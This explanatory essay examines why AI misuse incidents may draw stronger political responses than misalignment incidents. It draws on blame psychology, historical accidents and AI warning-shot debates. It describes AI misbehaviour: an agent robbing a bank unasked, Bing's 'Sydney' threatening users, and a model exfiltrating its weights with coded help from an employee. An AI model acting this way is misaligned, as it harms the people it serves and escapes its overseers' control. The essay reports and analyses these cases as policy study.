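# Why AI misuse and AI misalignment incidents draw different political responses

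## The claim and the terms it needs

AI risk researchers commonly distinguish misuse, in which a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, from misalignment, in which the system does something nobody wanted. The attributability asymmetry is the claim that governments and the public respond more strongly to misuse because misuse has a culprit whom police, courts and security agencies can pursue, while misalignment has none. If the claim is right, society may end up well defended against misuse but poorly defended against misalignment, even when the two dangers are equally large.

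Two invented cases show the difference between AI misuse and misalignment. Both involve an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that can browse, run code and send messages without step-by-step supervision. In the first case, a thief tells the agent to rob the customers of a certain bank. The agent finds a flaw in the bank's software and takes $2 million by morning. In the second, a trader tells a copy of the same agent to make as much money as it can, without mentioning banks, and goes to bed. The agent finds the same flaw and takes another $2 million by morning.

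The thief's case is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The trader's case is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Grace (2020), a researcher at AI Impacts, drew a similar distinction based on whether the people involved wanted the bad outcome or only the AI did. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the Google DeepMind researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a system misaligned only if it "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent, though they read "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned bias. They class harm that the system causes unknowingly as a mistake, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing it needs maintenance. Outsiders can rarely find out whether a model caused harm knowingly, so a definition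 without that condition is easier to apply to real events, though it also covers some events that Shah and colleagues would call mistakes.

The boundary between misuse and misalignment is blurry. The thief might ask for one account and the agent might empty a thousand. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, which would be both misuse and misalignment. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of real cases for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle. A trader who leaves a powerful agent running overnight without limits may well belong there. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo proposes dropping the distinction altogether, which he considers unhelpful both technically and for governance.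 That may be good advice for engineers, but the attributability asymmetry concerns how the public and officials sort events after they happen, and they can act on the distinction even if experts think it is a poor one.

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or to unauthorized action, excluding purely simulated tests. Both robberies qualify, and so would a break-in that took no money. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action against a larger danger. Most incidents are not warning shots. By Hoffmann's count, the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalogue, held more than 1,200 entries by October 2025, and few people could name five of them. Some writers use "warning shot" more narrowly. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines it as a "non-existential public display of misalignment". That definition would exclude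 the thief's robbery, so comparing responses to misuse and misalignment requires the wider one.

### Three things "attribution" can mean

Much of the confusion about the claim comes from the word "attribution", which can mean finding that AI was involved, that a particular system or person acted, or that someone is to blame.

An event can cause enormous harm without anyone finding that AI was involved. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay on which events could change AI policy, calls such a finding "attribution" and adds that what matters is whether people perceive AI as the cause, whether or not it was. In its example of a pandemic, a pathogen that someone designed with AI help might carry no trace of that help, and the public would then respond only to the disease. Similarly, a bank statement would not show that AI software had planned a theft.

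Technical attribution means establishing which system or person carried out an act. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, distinguishes between identifying the machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. AI agents make this harder, partly because there may be nobody at the keyboard. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the victim sees hostile traffic but cannot see which account started the agent, while the company that hosts the model keeps logs for every account but cannot tell which session did the damage.

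That gap exists whether or not the operator meant harm, so misuse is no easier to trace and, if anything, is harder. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then asking the hosting company to search its logs for it. This works well against a careless operator, but a malicious one can strip the phrase from incoming text, which forces investigators to use subtler markers.

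Blame attribution means deciding who is morally or legally at fault. In the trader's case, investigators might quickly identify the model, the account and the exact instruction but still not know who is to blame. It could be the trader, the agent's developer, the bank that left the hole open, or no one. Identifying Lin's "ultimately responsible" party involves both technical and blame attribution, because it takes legal and political judgment as well as facts. If the attributability asymmetry is real, it must arise mainly in blame attribution.

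Another of Lin's observations favors the claim. In computer security, people usually start asking who was responsible once they have decided that there was foul play, and they simply repair a system that misbehaves. On that pattern, people would look for a culprit in the thief's case and update the software in the trader's. But Lin notes that investigators sometimes presume malice because the behavior looks so deliberate. An agent that breaks into a bank looks like a burglar, so the trader's case would probably begin as a criminal inquiry and be reclassified later. Similarly, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, first looked like the work of unknown attackers.

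### The chain from harm to response

The claim is easiest to test as a chain of five steps, in which each step makes the next one possible.

| Step | The thief's agent | The trader's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Customers lose $2 million | Customers lose $2 million |
| Perceived cause | A robbery | A software fault, or a machine gone rogue |
| Culprit | The thief | Disputed, or none |
| Responsible institution | Police and prosecutors | Unclear |
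| Response | Manhunt, trial, calls for tougher controls | A patch, perhaps an inquiry |

According to the claim, the cases first differ in their perceived cause, and the trader's chain breaks at the culprit step or just after it. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* and the discussion beneath it, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) described two ways in which people mishear warnings that AI could be harmful without anyone intending it. They hear either a science-fiction story about a machine that wakes up and goes rogue, or "boring old robustness problems". Krueger was discussing arguments about future risk, but people can misread an incident in the same two ways.

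If people see the robbery as a bug, they don't need to blame anyone, and the matter ends when the developer ships a fix. People outside the company then have little reason to ask whether a more capable system will show the same tendency, which is the question an incident would have to raise to serve as a warning shot.

If people read it as the act of a machine with human motives, they can blame a greedy or rebellious program, but the police can't arrest a program. They may also not believe that explanation. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to Krueger, reports that newcomers tend to treat deliberate misuse as the real danger and the alternative as "weird sci-fi stuff", and keep assuming misuse even after 25 corrections. Such listeners might hear about the trader's agent, conclude that the trader must have ordered the theft, and so blame the wrong person.

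The rogue-machine reading weakens the political response if the public finds it silly, but may strengthen it if the public finds it credible. *Warning shots* (2026) reports a common expectation that governments will act on AI only after a system goes rogue and does serious damage. People who expect this think a frightening machine would move politicians. We can't tell from the claim alone which effect will occur.

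A more basic objection is that misalignment does have a culprit, the company that built the system. Krueger worried that calling such an event an "accident" absolves developers who should have known better. Several people who replied disagreed. Byrnes pointed out that people are often blamed for accidents, and Rohin Shah gave the example of Boeing, which the public blames for the 737 MAX crashes. If they are right, the company in the trader's case is a larger and easier target for blame than a thief in hiding. Experiments such as those in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) test whom people blame.

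The institutional step is partly in place for misalignment. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI models, cites risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". Its definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be theft if a human had committed it. The trader's agent fits that description except in scale, since the law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage or lost property. When harm of that kind occurs, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. Misalignment incidents on that scale therefore have an official place to be reported, but the office only collects reports and does not pursue anyone.

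Even where the chain holds for misuse, the political response may not target AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a hostile state that uses AI to attack power or water systems during a wider crisis, and predicts that this state "will absorb the backlash rather than the enabling technology". Similarly, a jury can send the thief to prison while the agent stays on sale. A culprit may therefore make a society respond more strongly without making the response much better at reducing danger.

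### Sleepwalk bias and residual risk

The asymmetry matters beyond fairness between victims because forecasts of disaster depend on how people will respond. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that forecasters tend to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they see coming. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to let revolution happen, and later writers expected the world to run into resource shortages or the Y2K computer bug without adjusting. Schubert called this error sleepwalk bias and suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will change it, and people confuse predictions ("this will happen") with warnings ("this will happen unless we act").

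The evidence for the bias is a handful of examples, and readers quickly supplied opposite ones, such as the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert answered that the claim was about averages: people sleepwalk into some disasters, but less often than forecasters suppose. Schubert also listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster comes too fast for anyone to react.
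- People cannot easily observe whether it is coming.
- It is not salient enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way of a joint response.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than it first seemed.

The attributability asymmetry would work mainly through salience, since people easily notice an event with a villain and keep paying attention to it. Misalignment may also be less observable than misuse, if people treat its early signs as bugs. Schubert suspected that forecasters do not distinguish enough between disasters that people will sleepwalk into and those they won't, and recommended modeling the response to each risk separately.

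Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, applied the argument to AI. Barnett criticized the "assumption of an inattentive humanity" in many stories about AI catastrophe and urged people to ask which problems society would solve without their help. Barnett's answers do not divide problems into misuse and misalignment. Barnett gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt, before 2035, rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, which is clearly a misalignment problem. Barnett reasoned that people plan ahead and listen to experts, and that AI improves gradually enough for researchers to demonstrate its failures. These reasons apply even when there is no culprit. Barnett expected more neglect of slower problems, such as a long drift in the values of future AI systems.

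A purely illustrative calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that misuse and misalignment each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody responds, and that society's response removes 70% of the misuse risk but only 30% of the misalignment risk. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after society has responded, is the starting risk multiplied by the share that the response leaves in place:

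- Misuse: 10% × 0.3 = 3%
- Misalignment: 10% × 0.7 = 7%

The two risks looked equal, but misalignment now leaves more than twice as much risk as misuse. With the same response rates, misuse would have to start at about 23% to leave as much. This difference is relevant to anyone choosing where to put money or a career.

The calculation works only if the 10% figures don't already account for the response. A forecaster who applies the discount to a figure that already allows for regulation counts the effect of regulation twice. For this reason, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making two conditional forecasts, one assuming no response and one assuming a response. It also suggests that some of the wide disagreement about AI risk comes from people assuming different responses without saying so.

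The two risks also affect each other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that does what its user wants will also do what a thief wants. Shah and colleagues include monitoring and access limits among the defenses against both dangers, so a crackdown prompted by the thief could also apply to the trader's agent. This would narrow the gap between 3% and 7%, perhaps by a lot.

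### What would count against the claim

A misalignment incident that drew as strong a political response as comparable misuse would be evidence against the attributability asymmetry. Because the claim is about general tendencies, one such case would weaken it and several would refute it. Two incidents are comparable if they caused losses of similar size to similar victims and happened at about the same time, since public concern about AI changes from year to year. Officials who act while they still believe a human attacker is responsible are responding to misuse, so only their response after they learn otherwise tests the claim.

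A strong response to a misalignment incident would also count against the claim if it blamed the developer for carelessness, since it would show that people can find a culprit for misalignment when they look for one. Counting headlines is a weaker test. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database depends on journalism, and so probably overrepresents attention-grabbing cases of human misuse relative to duller kinds of harm. More stories about misuse might mean that misuse is more common, or that reporters prefer stories with a villain.

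## Culprits, accidents and political response before AI

Long before AI, governments dealt with harms both with and without culprits. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone described how people fight over which kind a given harm is. She argued that a bad condition becomes a political problem only when people see it as something that human action caused and could change. A causal story is a political account of what caused a problem and who is responsible for it.

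### Four causal stories

Stone sorted causal stories by asking whether someone acted on purpose and whether they intended the consequences. The answers give four types.

| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional: assault, a conspiracy that works | Inadvertent: side effects, carelessness, neglect |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical: machines, or people who carry out someone else's will | Accidental: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |

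*Developing Causal Stories*, part of a public administration textbook, gives examples of different kinds of causal story. Its example of an intentional story is cigarette manufacturers that kept selling tobacco after receiving evidence of its dangers. An inadvertent story is that the No Child Left Behind Act, a US law meant to close gaps in school achievement, led schools to neglect art and history in favor of tested subjects. A mechanical story involves an official who applies a rule to the letter without using any discretion.

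An intentional story suggests punishment as the remedy, an inadvertent one suggests better rules or more care, and an accidental one suggests little beyond relief and repairs. People who want action therefore argue that a problem is not an accident, while people who fear blame argue that it is. *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015) quotes Stone's description of such conflicts as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". Stone added that a causal story makes certain actors the legitimate "fixers". A security agency that wants a larger role in AI thus has a reason to prefer a story about attackers.

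If a thief orders an AI agent to rob a bank, the theft is intentional, and nobody is likely to dispute that. If a trader's agent robs the bank unasked, the theft is harder to classify. The trader meant to give the instruction and the developer meant to build the agent, but neither intended a theft, so the natural category is inadvertent. The developer would probably prefer to call it an accident, and Stone's examples of accidents include machines that run amok. The bank might answer that the developer knew the agent cut corners and sold it anyway. Misuse therefore starts in the category that draws the strongest reaction, while someone has to argue for moving misalignment toward it.

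The word "mechanical" suits the thief's AI agent much better than the trader's. Stone's definition, which *Developing Causal Stories* quotes, covers things that have "no will of their own" but that people design, program or train "to produce certain consequences". The thief's agent did what its user wanted, but the trader's agent produced consequences that nobody had trained it to produce. People might also dispute that the trader's agent has no will of its own, since it found and exploited a flaw without anyone suggesting either step. If they decide that it acted purposefully, they will tell an intentional story in which a machine has the role that Stone reserved for people.

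Blaming a technical fault can also protect the people in charge of a machine. In 2018, human error caused Hawaii's emergency system to send a false warning of an incoming missile, but officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the system.

### Why intended harm looks larger

The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found that people see a harm as larger when they think someone meant it. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes an experiment in which 80 participants read about a chief executive whose poor investment cut employees' pay. Some read that the executive had invested badly on purpose, and others that it was a mistake. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but participants who read the deliberate version rated the harm 39% larger on a scale from 0 to 100.

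In another experiment, 55 participants read about a town that had lost its water, saw the itemized losses in quick succession, and estimated the total in dollars instead of giving a rating. The true total was $2,862. Those who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose guessed $5,120 on average, while the comparison group guessed $2,753. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, the exaggeration persisted even when participants could earn money by being accurate.

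Scientific American says the comparison group read about an accidental diversion, but the Association for Psychological Science says it read about a drought. If it was a drought, the experiment compared deliberate harm with a natural event, and the extra money might reflect human involvement as much as intent. The pay experiment avoids this problem because an executive caused the loss in both versions.

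In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske attributed the whole effect to people's motivation to blame, arguing that participants exaggerated the damage to build a case against someone. People who badly want to blame a careless company might therefore exaggerate the damage somewhat too. Ames and Fiske also suggested that policymakers may spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism relative to malnutrition or global warming, which is a large inference from experiments of this size.

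Professional training does not seem to remove the effect. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and laypeople all rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the researchers had matched the range of harms. The gap was wider among judges and attorneys, who rated the accidental harms as milder than laypeople did and the intentional harms about the same.

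The premium people place on preventing intentional harm varies with the method and the people studied. *When Patients Are Assailants*, a study of how workers value safety, put the value of avoiding one workplace injury at around $200,000. Participants outside health care wanted about $40,000 more, or roughly a fifth, when the injury came from intentional harm. Health care workers generally wanted no premium. Governments' spending on different dangers often varies by far more than either this premium or the near-doubling in the water experiment, so these effects can explain only part of the difference.

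### Looking for someone to blame

When an event has no obvious culprit, people may look for one. In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) asked 174 students to name the primary cause of a car crash. John was speeding home to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine from his parents, depending on the version. He drove the same way in both, but 69 of 87 students named him as the primary cause when he was hiding cocaine, compared with 43 of 87 when he was hiding the present.

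Alicke also varied what else contributed to the crash. When there was oil on the road or a branch hiding a stop sign, students rated John's responsibility at nearly 8 out of 10. When the other driver had run a stop sign, they rated it at about 4. The other driver's action reduced John's blame much more than the oil or the branch did, though running a stop sign may just be a better explanation for a crash.

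Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, turned such findings into a general model. On this model, blame depends on how much control a person seems to have had, which involves three things:

- whether the person freely chose the act
- whether the act caused the harm
- whether the person wanted and foresaw the harm

Alicke argued that ordinary observers often start from an emotional reaction to the harm and the people involved, whereas an ideal judge would assess the evidence before deciding on blame. These observers then demand less proof, exaggerate how much control the person had, or search for evidence that supports the blame they already want to assign.

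In the model, people blame by default and prefer human causes to environmental ones, partly because it is easier to imagine a driver slowing down than a storm holding off. Even thin evidence of human involvement can be enough for them to blame someone. Alicke's example is TWA Flight 800, an airliner whose crash off Long Island in 1996 soon led to unfounded rumors of a military conspiracy.

If Alicke is right, people will soon find someone to blame for harm that nobody ordered. They would blame the trader, the developer or the bank rather than the trader's agent. Misalignment incidents would then have several possible culprits but no agreed one, which would hinder a political response less than having no culprit at all.

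*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) treats ordinary observers as more reasonable, arguing that people need grounds, or "warrant", to blame someone. When the harm was unintended, the grounds are that someone had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review, reports that people across cultures blame intentional violations more, but also blame unforeseen harm if they think someone should have foreseen it. An AI developer is an obvious candidate for blame on either theory.

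People can judge a harm intentional rather than inadvertent even when the company that caused it did not want it. *Moral judgment as information processing* reviews a well-known experiment in which a chief executive adopts a profitable program with a harmful side effect and says, "I don't care at all about harming the environment". Most people judged that the executive harmed the environment intentionally. When the side effect was helpful and the executive cared just as little, most judged the help unintentional. A developer that released an agent despite internal warnings would be in much the same position as the executive in the harmful case.

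According to *Which Matters More*, people forgive unintended harm more readily when it is mild than when it is severe. The absence of someone who intended harm should therefore reduce the reaction most when an incident is small. This is unfortunate because small incidents are the warning shots that do the least harm.

### Terrorism and climate change

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made the best-known political argument from this kind of psychology in a Los Angeles Times essay, reproduced in Gilbert's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). Gilbert asked why Americans feared terrorism more than global warming, and argued that people evolved to respond to threats with four features: a human agent with intentions, an offense against moral feeling, immediate danger and sudden change. As evidence for the role of a human agent, Gilbert said that people worried more about anthrax, which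 killed roughly zero people a year, than about influenza, which killed 250,000 to 500,000.

Gilbert also guessed that few people would remember the date if lightning had sent two airplanes into a New York skyscraper. He may be right, but accidents can hold public attention for decades, as the Titanic and Chernobyl have.

Gilbert describes terrorism as having all four features and global warming as having none, so comparing them cannot show how much the human agent matters by itself. If an AI agent emptied bank accounts overnight, the harm would be sudden and immediate, and the theft would offend nearly everyone. Only the human villain would be missing. Gilbert's argument implies that political responses to misuse and to this kind of misalignment should differ less than responses to terrorism and climate change. A slow drift in the values of AI systems, which Barnett expected society to neglect,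 would be much more like global warming.

In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) noted that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than the expected cost of the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty it had declined to ratify. He argued that people compare costs and benefits intuitively. Americans expected fighting terrorism to benefit them soon, but they expected climate measures to cost them a lot and to help mainly people in other countries or later generations.

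Sunstein identified four influences on those judgments:

- **Availability:** people judge a risk by how easily they can think of an example.
- **Probability neglect:** they focus on a bad outcome and ignore how unlikely it is.
- **Outrage:** they react more strongly to a wrong than to a misfortune.
- **Myopia:** they give too little weight to the future.

Of the factors in Sunstein's account, only outrage depends directly on having someone to blame. An accident can also make a risk easy to imagine and show that the danger is already here, and Sunstein expected that "a salient incident" might change American views on climate change. Cost matters too, so if the fix were cheap after a misalignment incident and expensive after a misuse incident, his account could predict more support for acting on misalignment.

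In a later column, *Why the apathy on climate change?*, Sunstein pointed to the depletion of the ozone layer. It also had no enemy behind it, but the public took notice because people feared a huge rise in skin cancer. In 1987, governments agreed to restrict the chemicals responsible.

### Accidents that brought regulation

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which move an issue up the political agenda. By his 1997 definition, which Warnement quotes, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Intent is not part of the definition, so an AI malfunction could qualify. A malfunction that a company discovers privately and discloses weeks later might not, because policymakers and the public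 would not learn of it as it happened.

In March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody died and little radiation escaped. A presidential commission blamed the operators' training, the utility that ran the plant, the reactor's manufacturer and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The regulator stopped licensing new plants for about a year, then imposed new rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. Prosecutors later charged the utility, but for falsifying leak tests before the accident. The accident became a national issue partly because a movement against nuclear power already existed and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier.

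The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The United States mostly escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it. The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and by October the United States had a law requiring drug companies to prove that their products worked. Critics blamed the drug companies and the weak rules on testing. West Germany had thousands of victims and the drug's original maker to blame, but it had no equivalent of the FDA and did not require companies to prove that new drugs were safe and effective until it passed a law in 1976.

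The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the closest of the three cases to AI misalignment, because automated software did something its designers did not intend. Acting on a faulty sensor reading, the software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. Much of the early discussion concerned the airline's maintenance and crew, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued instructions for pilots but let the plane keep flying. The second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. The public blamed Boeing, while congressional investigators also blamed the FAA for trusting Boeing too much. Congress tightened the certification of new aircraft in 2020. Prosecutors charged one individual, a former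 Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

In all three cases, a regulator could already withhold a license, an approval or permission to fly, so it could act before a legislature had agreed on who was at fault. Thalidomide is the most informative case because the drug and the kind of injury were the same in both countries. The response came about 14 years earlier in the country with a strong regulator and few victims, though other differences between the countries may also have mattered.

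Governments can also respond more easily when proposals already exist. Senator Estes Kefauver had been promoting a drug bill before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. Birkland found a similar pattern in aviation security, where earlier disasters had already prompted debate about many of the measures that governments adopted after the September 11 attacks.

These accidents are famous partly because they led to new rules, so they can't be used to judge how often accidents lead to new rules. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, partly because of software errors, and several died. It had a known manufacturer, and the FDA already regulated it. The FDA made the manufacturer correct the machine, but there was no national outcry like the one after Three Mile Island, where nobody died. Warnement's comparison of hurricanes and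 earthquakes suggests one reason. The remedies for earthquake damage are so technical that debate tends to stay among specialists, which the political scientist Peter May called "policies without publics". Fixing a misaligned AI agent is at least as technical as reinforcing a building.

### Can an organization replace a villain?

TWA Flight 800 allows a comparison within a single event, because officials first suspected a bomb. Within about a week of the crash, which killed 230 people, President Clinton announced a commission on aviation safety and security. Congress wrote several of the commission's security proposals into law less than three months after the crash. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapor in a tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. The FAA did not require airlines to make such tanks less flammable until 2008, 12 years after the crash. Engineers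 needed some of that time to develop a practical system, but the suspected attack still led to a law much sooner than the accident led to its main remedy.

A suspected culprit can prompt a political response even if never caught. In 1982, someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area and killed seven people. Police never charged anyone with the murders, but within six weeks the FDA required tamper-resistant packaging for many over-the-counter medicines. The attributability asymmetry centers on a culprit whom institutions can pursue, but the Tylenol case suggests that evidence of malice may be enough if some institution can also act on the product.

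An identifiable organization can provoke much of the same political response as a deliberate culprit, but people usually need more evidence first. They react to a poisoner as soon as they suspect one. To react as strongly to a company, they usually have to believe that it was careless or ignored a warning, and investigators may take months to find evidence of that. In the meantime, the company can describe the incident as an accident and fix the fault. Boeing was able to present the first 737 MAX crash this way until the second one happened.

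A company is also a useful target for pressure because it can change the product that caused the harm. Judging by the older record, small misalignment incidents will draw less reaction than misuse of the same size, especially if the developer can fix the fault quickly. A severe misalignment incident that followed ignored warnings could draw as strong a reaction as misuse, though probably a slower one. The reaction would depend heavily on whether a regulator already had the power to take the system out of use.

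## Early arguments about AI warning shots

Before AI had caused any serious incident, people who feared an AI catastrophe often hoped that a smaller disaster would come first, frighten the public, and lead governments to regulate AI, much as they had regulated drugs after thalidomide. Others doubted that any event would have this effect. A 2024 forum comment came close to stating the attributability asymmetry, but gave a different reason for the difference in political responses.

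### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known argument against waiting for a clear signal in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017). The essay describes a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so they watch each other to see whether it is all right to be afraid. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

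Yudkowsky predicted that no such alarm would sound for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. He expected warning signs, but they were "always going to be arguable". When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought, rather than that AGI was near. One reader suggested that an "AI Chernobyl", such as an AI virus attacking a nuclear power station, would change public attitudes immediately.

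The essay is about signs that AGI is close, not about disasters, and it doesn't distinguish misuse from misalignment. But its reasoning suggests a difference between them. Officials risk little embarrassment by demanding action after a thief uses AI to rob a bank, because everyone agrees that robbery is wrong. If they demand action because a model behaved strangely, they may seem to have been influenced by science fiction.

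### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Its responses became the first widely seen case of AI misbehavior that people saw both as a bug and as a sign of personality.

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked with Bing's chatbot for two hours and described the exchange in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). Roose asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot said it wanted to be free and alive, and later mentioned engineering a deadly virus before a safety filter deleted the message. It then called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, told Roose it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then told him again that it loved him.

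The Times put the story on its front page. Other testers had similar experiences. The chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). In *AI #1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected its threats to users, including one to a man who had published its rules: "My rules are more important than not harming you."

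Roose gave both readings in the same column. He wrote that Sydney had seemed like "a moody, manic-depressive teenager" trapped in a search engine during their conversation, but afterward he attributed the exchange to "earthly, computational forces".

Microsoft treated the behavior as a product fault. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, it explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that the model might copy the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day.

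AI specialists disagreed about what Bing Chat's behavior meant. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* and worried that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models. Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database compared the conversation to improvised theater in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023). Karnofsky asked in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* whether these were the first signs of serious danger and answered "yes and no". *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* disputed Yudkowsky's prediction, largely because the chatbot seemed so intelligent rather than because it threatened people.

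Critics could also blame a company. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told NPR that Microsoft had not released the chatbot responsibly. The criticism grew when people found an earlier complaint, described in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023). In November 2022, a user in India had written on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become abusive. When the user threatened to report it, it supposedly replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Fortune could not confirm that the messages were authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged that it had been testing a chatbot with that name in India. The complaint drew little attention until a Times columnist had a similar experience three months later.

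The Sydney incident is weak evidence about whether misuse would have drawn a stronger response. It did hardly any harm, and Microsoft could stop the worst of it within days, so politicians might not have paid much attention even if someone had caused it deliberately.

### Warning shots as conclusions

In 2024, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen drew a general lesson from the episode in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, arguing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In a warning shot as Gwern defines it, nothing bad has happened yet, so anyone who isn't already worried can call the event a minor bug. People who promise to worry once they see a warning shot therefore haven't said what would convince them.

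Gwern expected warning shots to look incompetent and even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill someone. Adults laugh at the child because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent, but they have no such assurance about AI. Sydney did become a joke. People set its messages to music, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". By then, users were getting Sydney-like messages from newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, which had probably learned the character from online text about the original. Gwern thought the patches had never fixed the underlying problem.

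*The Lemoine Effect*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, describes a similar pattern. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. When better technology makes the concern more reasonable, they have learned to ignore it. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient.

Misalignment is also harder to notice when it looks like incompetence. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, a set of forecasts, includes a scenario in which AI financial assistants put their users' money into Ponzi schemes. It predicts little alarm, because people would find it hard to tell whether the assistants were misaligned or just incompetent. If a swindler used AI to run such a scheme, the intent would be clear.

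Gwern's argument applies best to events that do little or no harm. Even some of those have led to action, as Three Mile Island did. People can also avoid the circularity by saying in advance which event would change their minds.

### What would alarm national security officials

In 2024, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a question on the forum LessWrong, invited readers to suggest an event that would make more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development.

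The researcher Peter Barnett suggested catching a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's control. It might copy them somewhere without realizing that the place was still secure, or exchange coded messages with an employee who was helping it escape. Barnett thought this would show that the model was highly capable and clearly misaligned.

A reply to Barnett objected that this would impress people who already knew the arguments about AI risk, but perhaps not the government. Officials without that background might conclude that "something weird happened but then the company caught it and fixed it". The commenter expected national security officials to be more concerned about events such as these:

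- An AI system proves able to create new weapons of mass destruction.
- Someone uses AI to hack critical infrastructure, or to find software flaws that impress intelligence agencies.
- AI's military capabilities suddenly increase.

This resembles the attributability asymmetry, but it doesn't depend on having someone to blame, since only the hacking example clearly has a culprit. The commenter argued that officials respond to things that seem intuitively scary, but need a theory to see why a model copying itself matters. If that's right, a misaligned system could alarm them too, provided it did something they would recognize as an attack.

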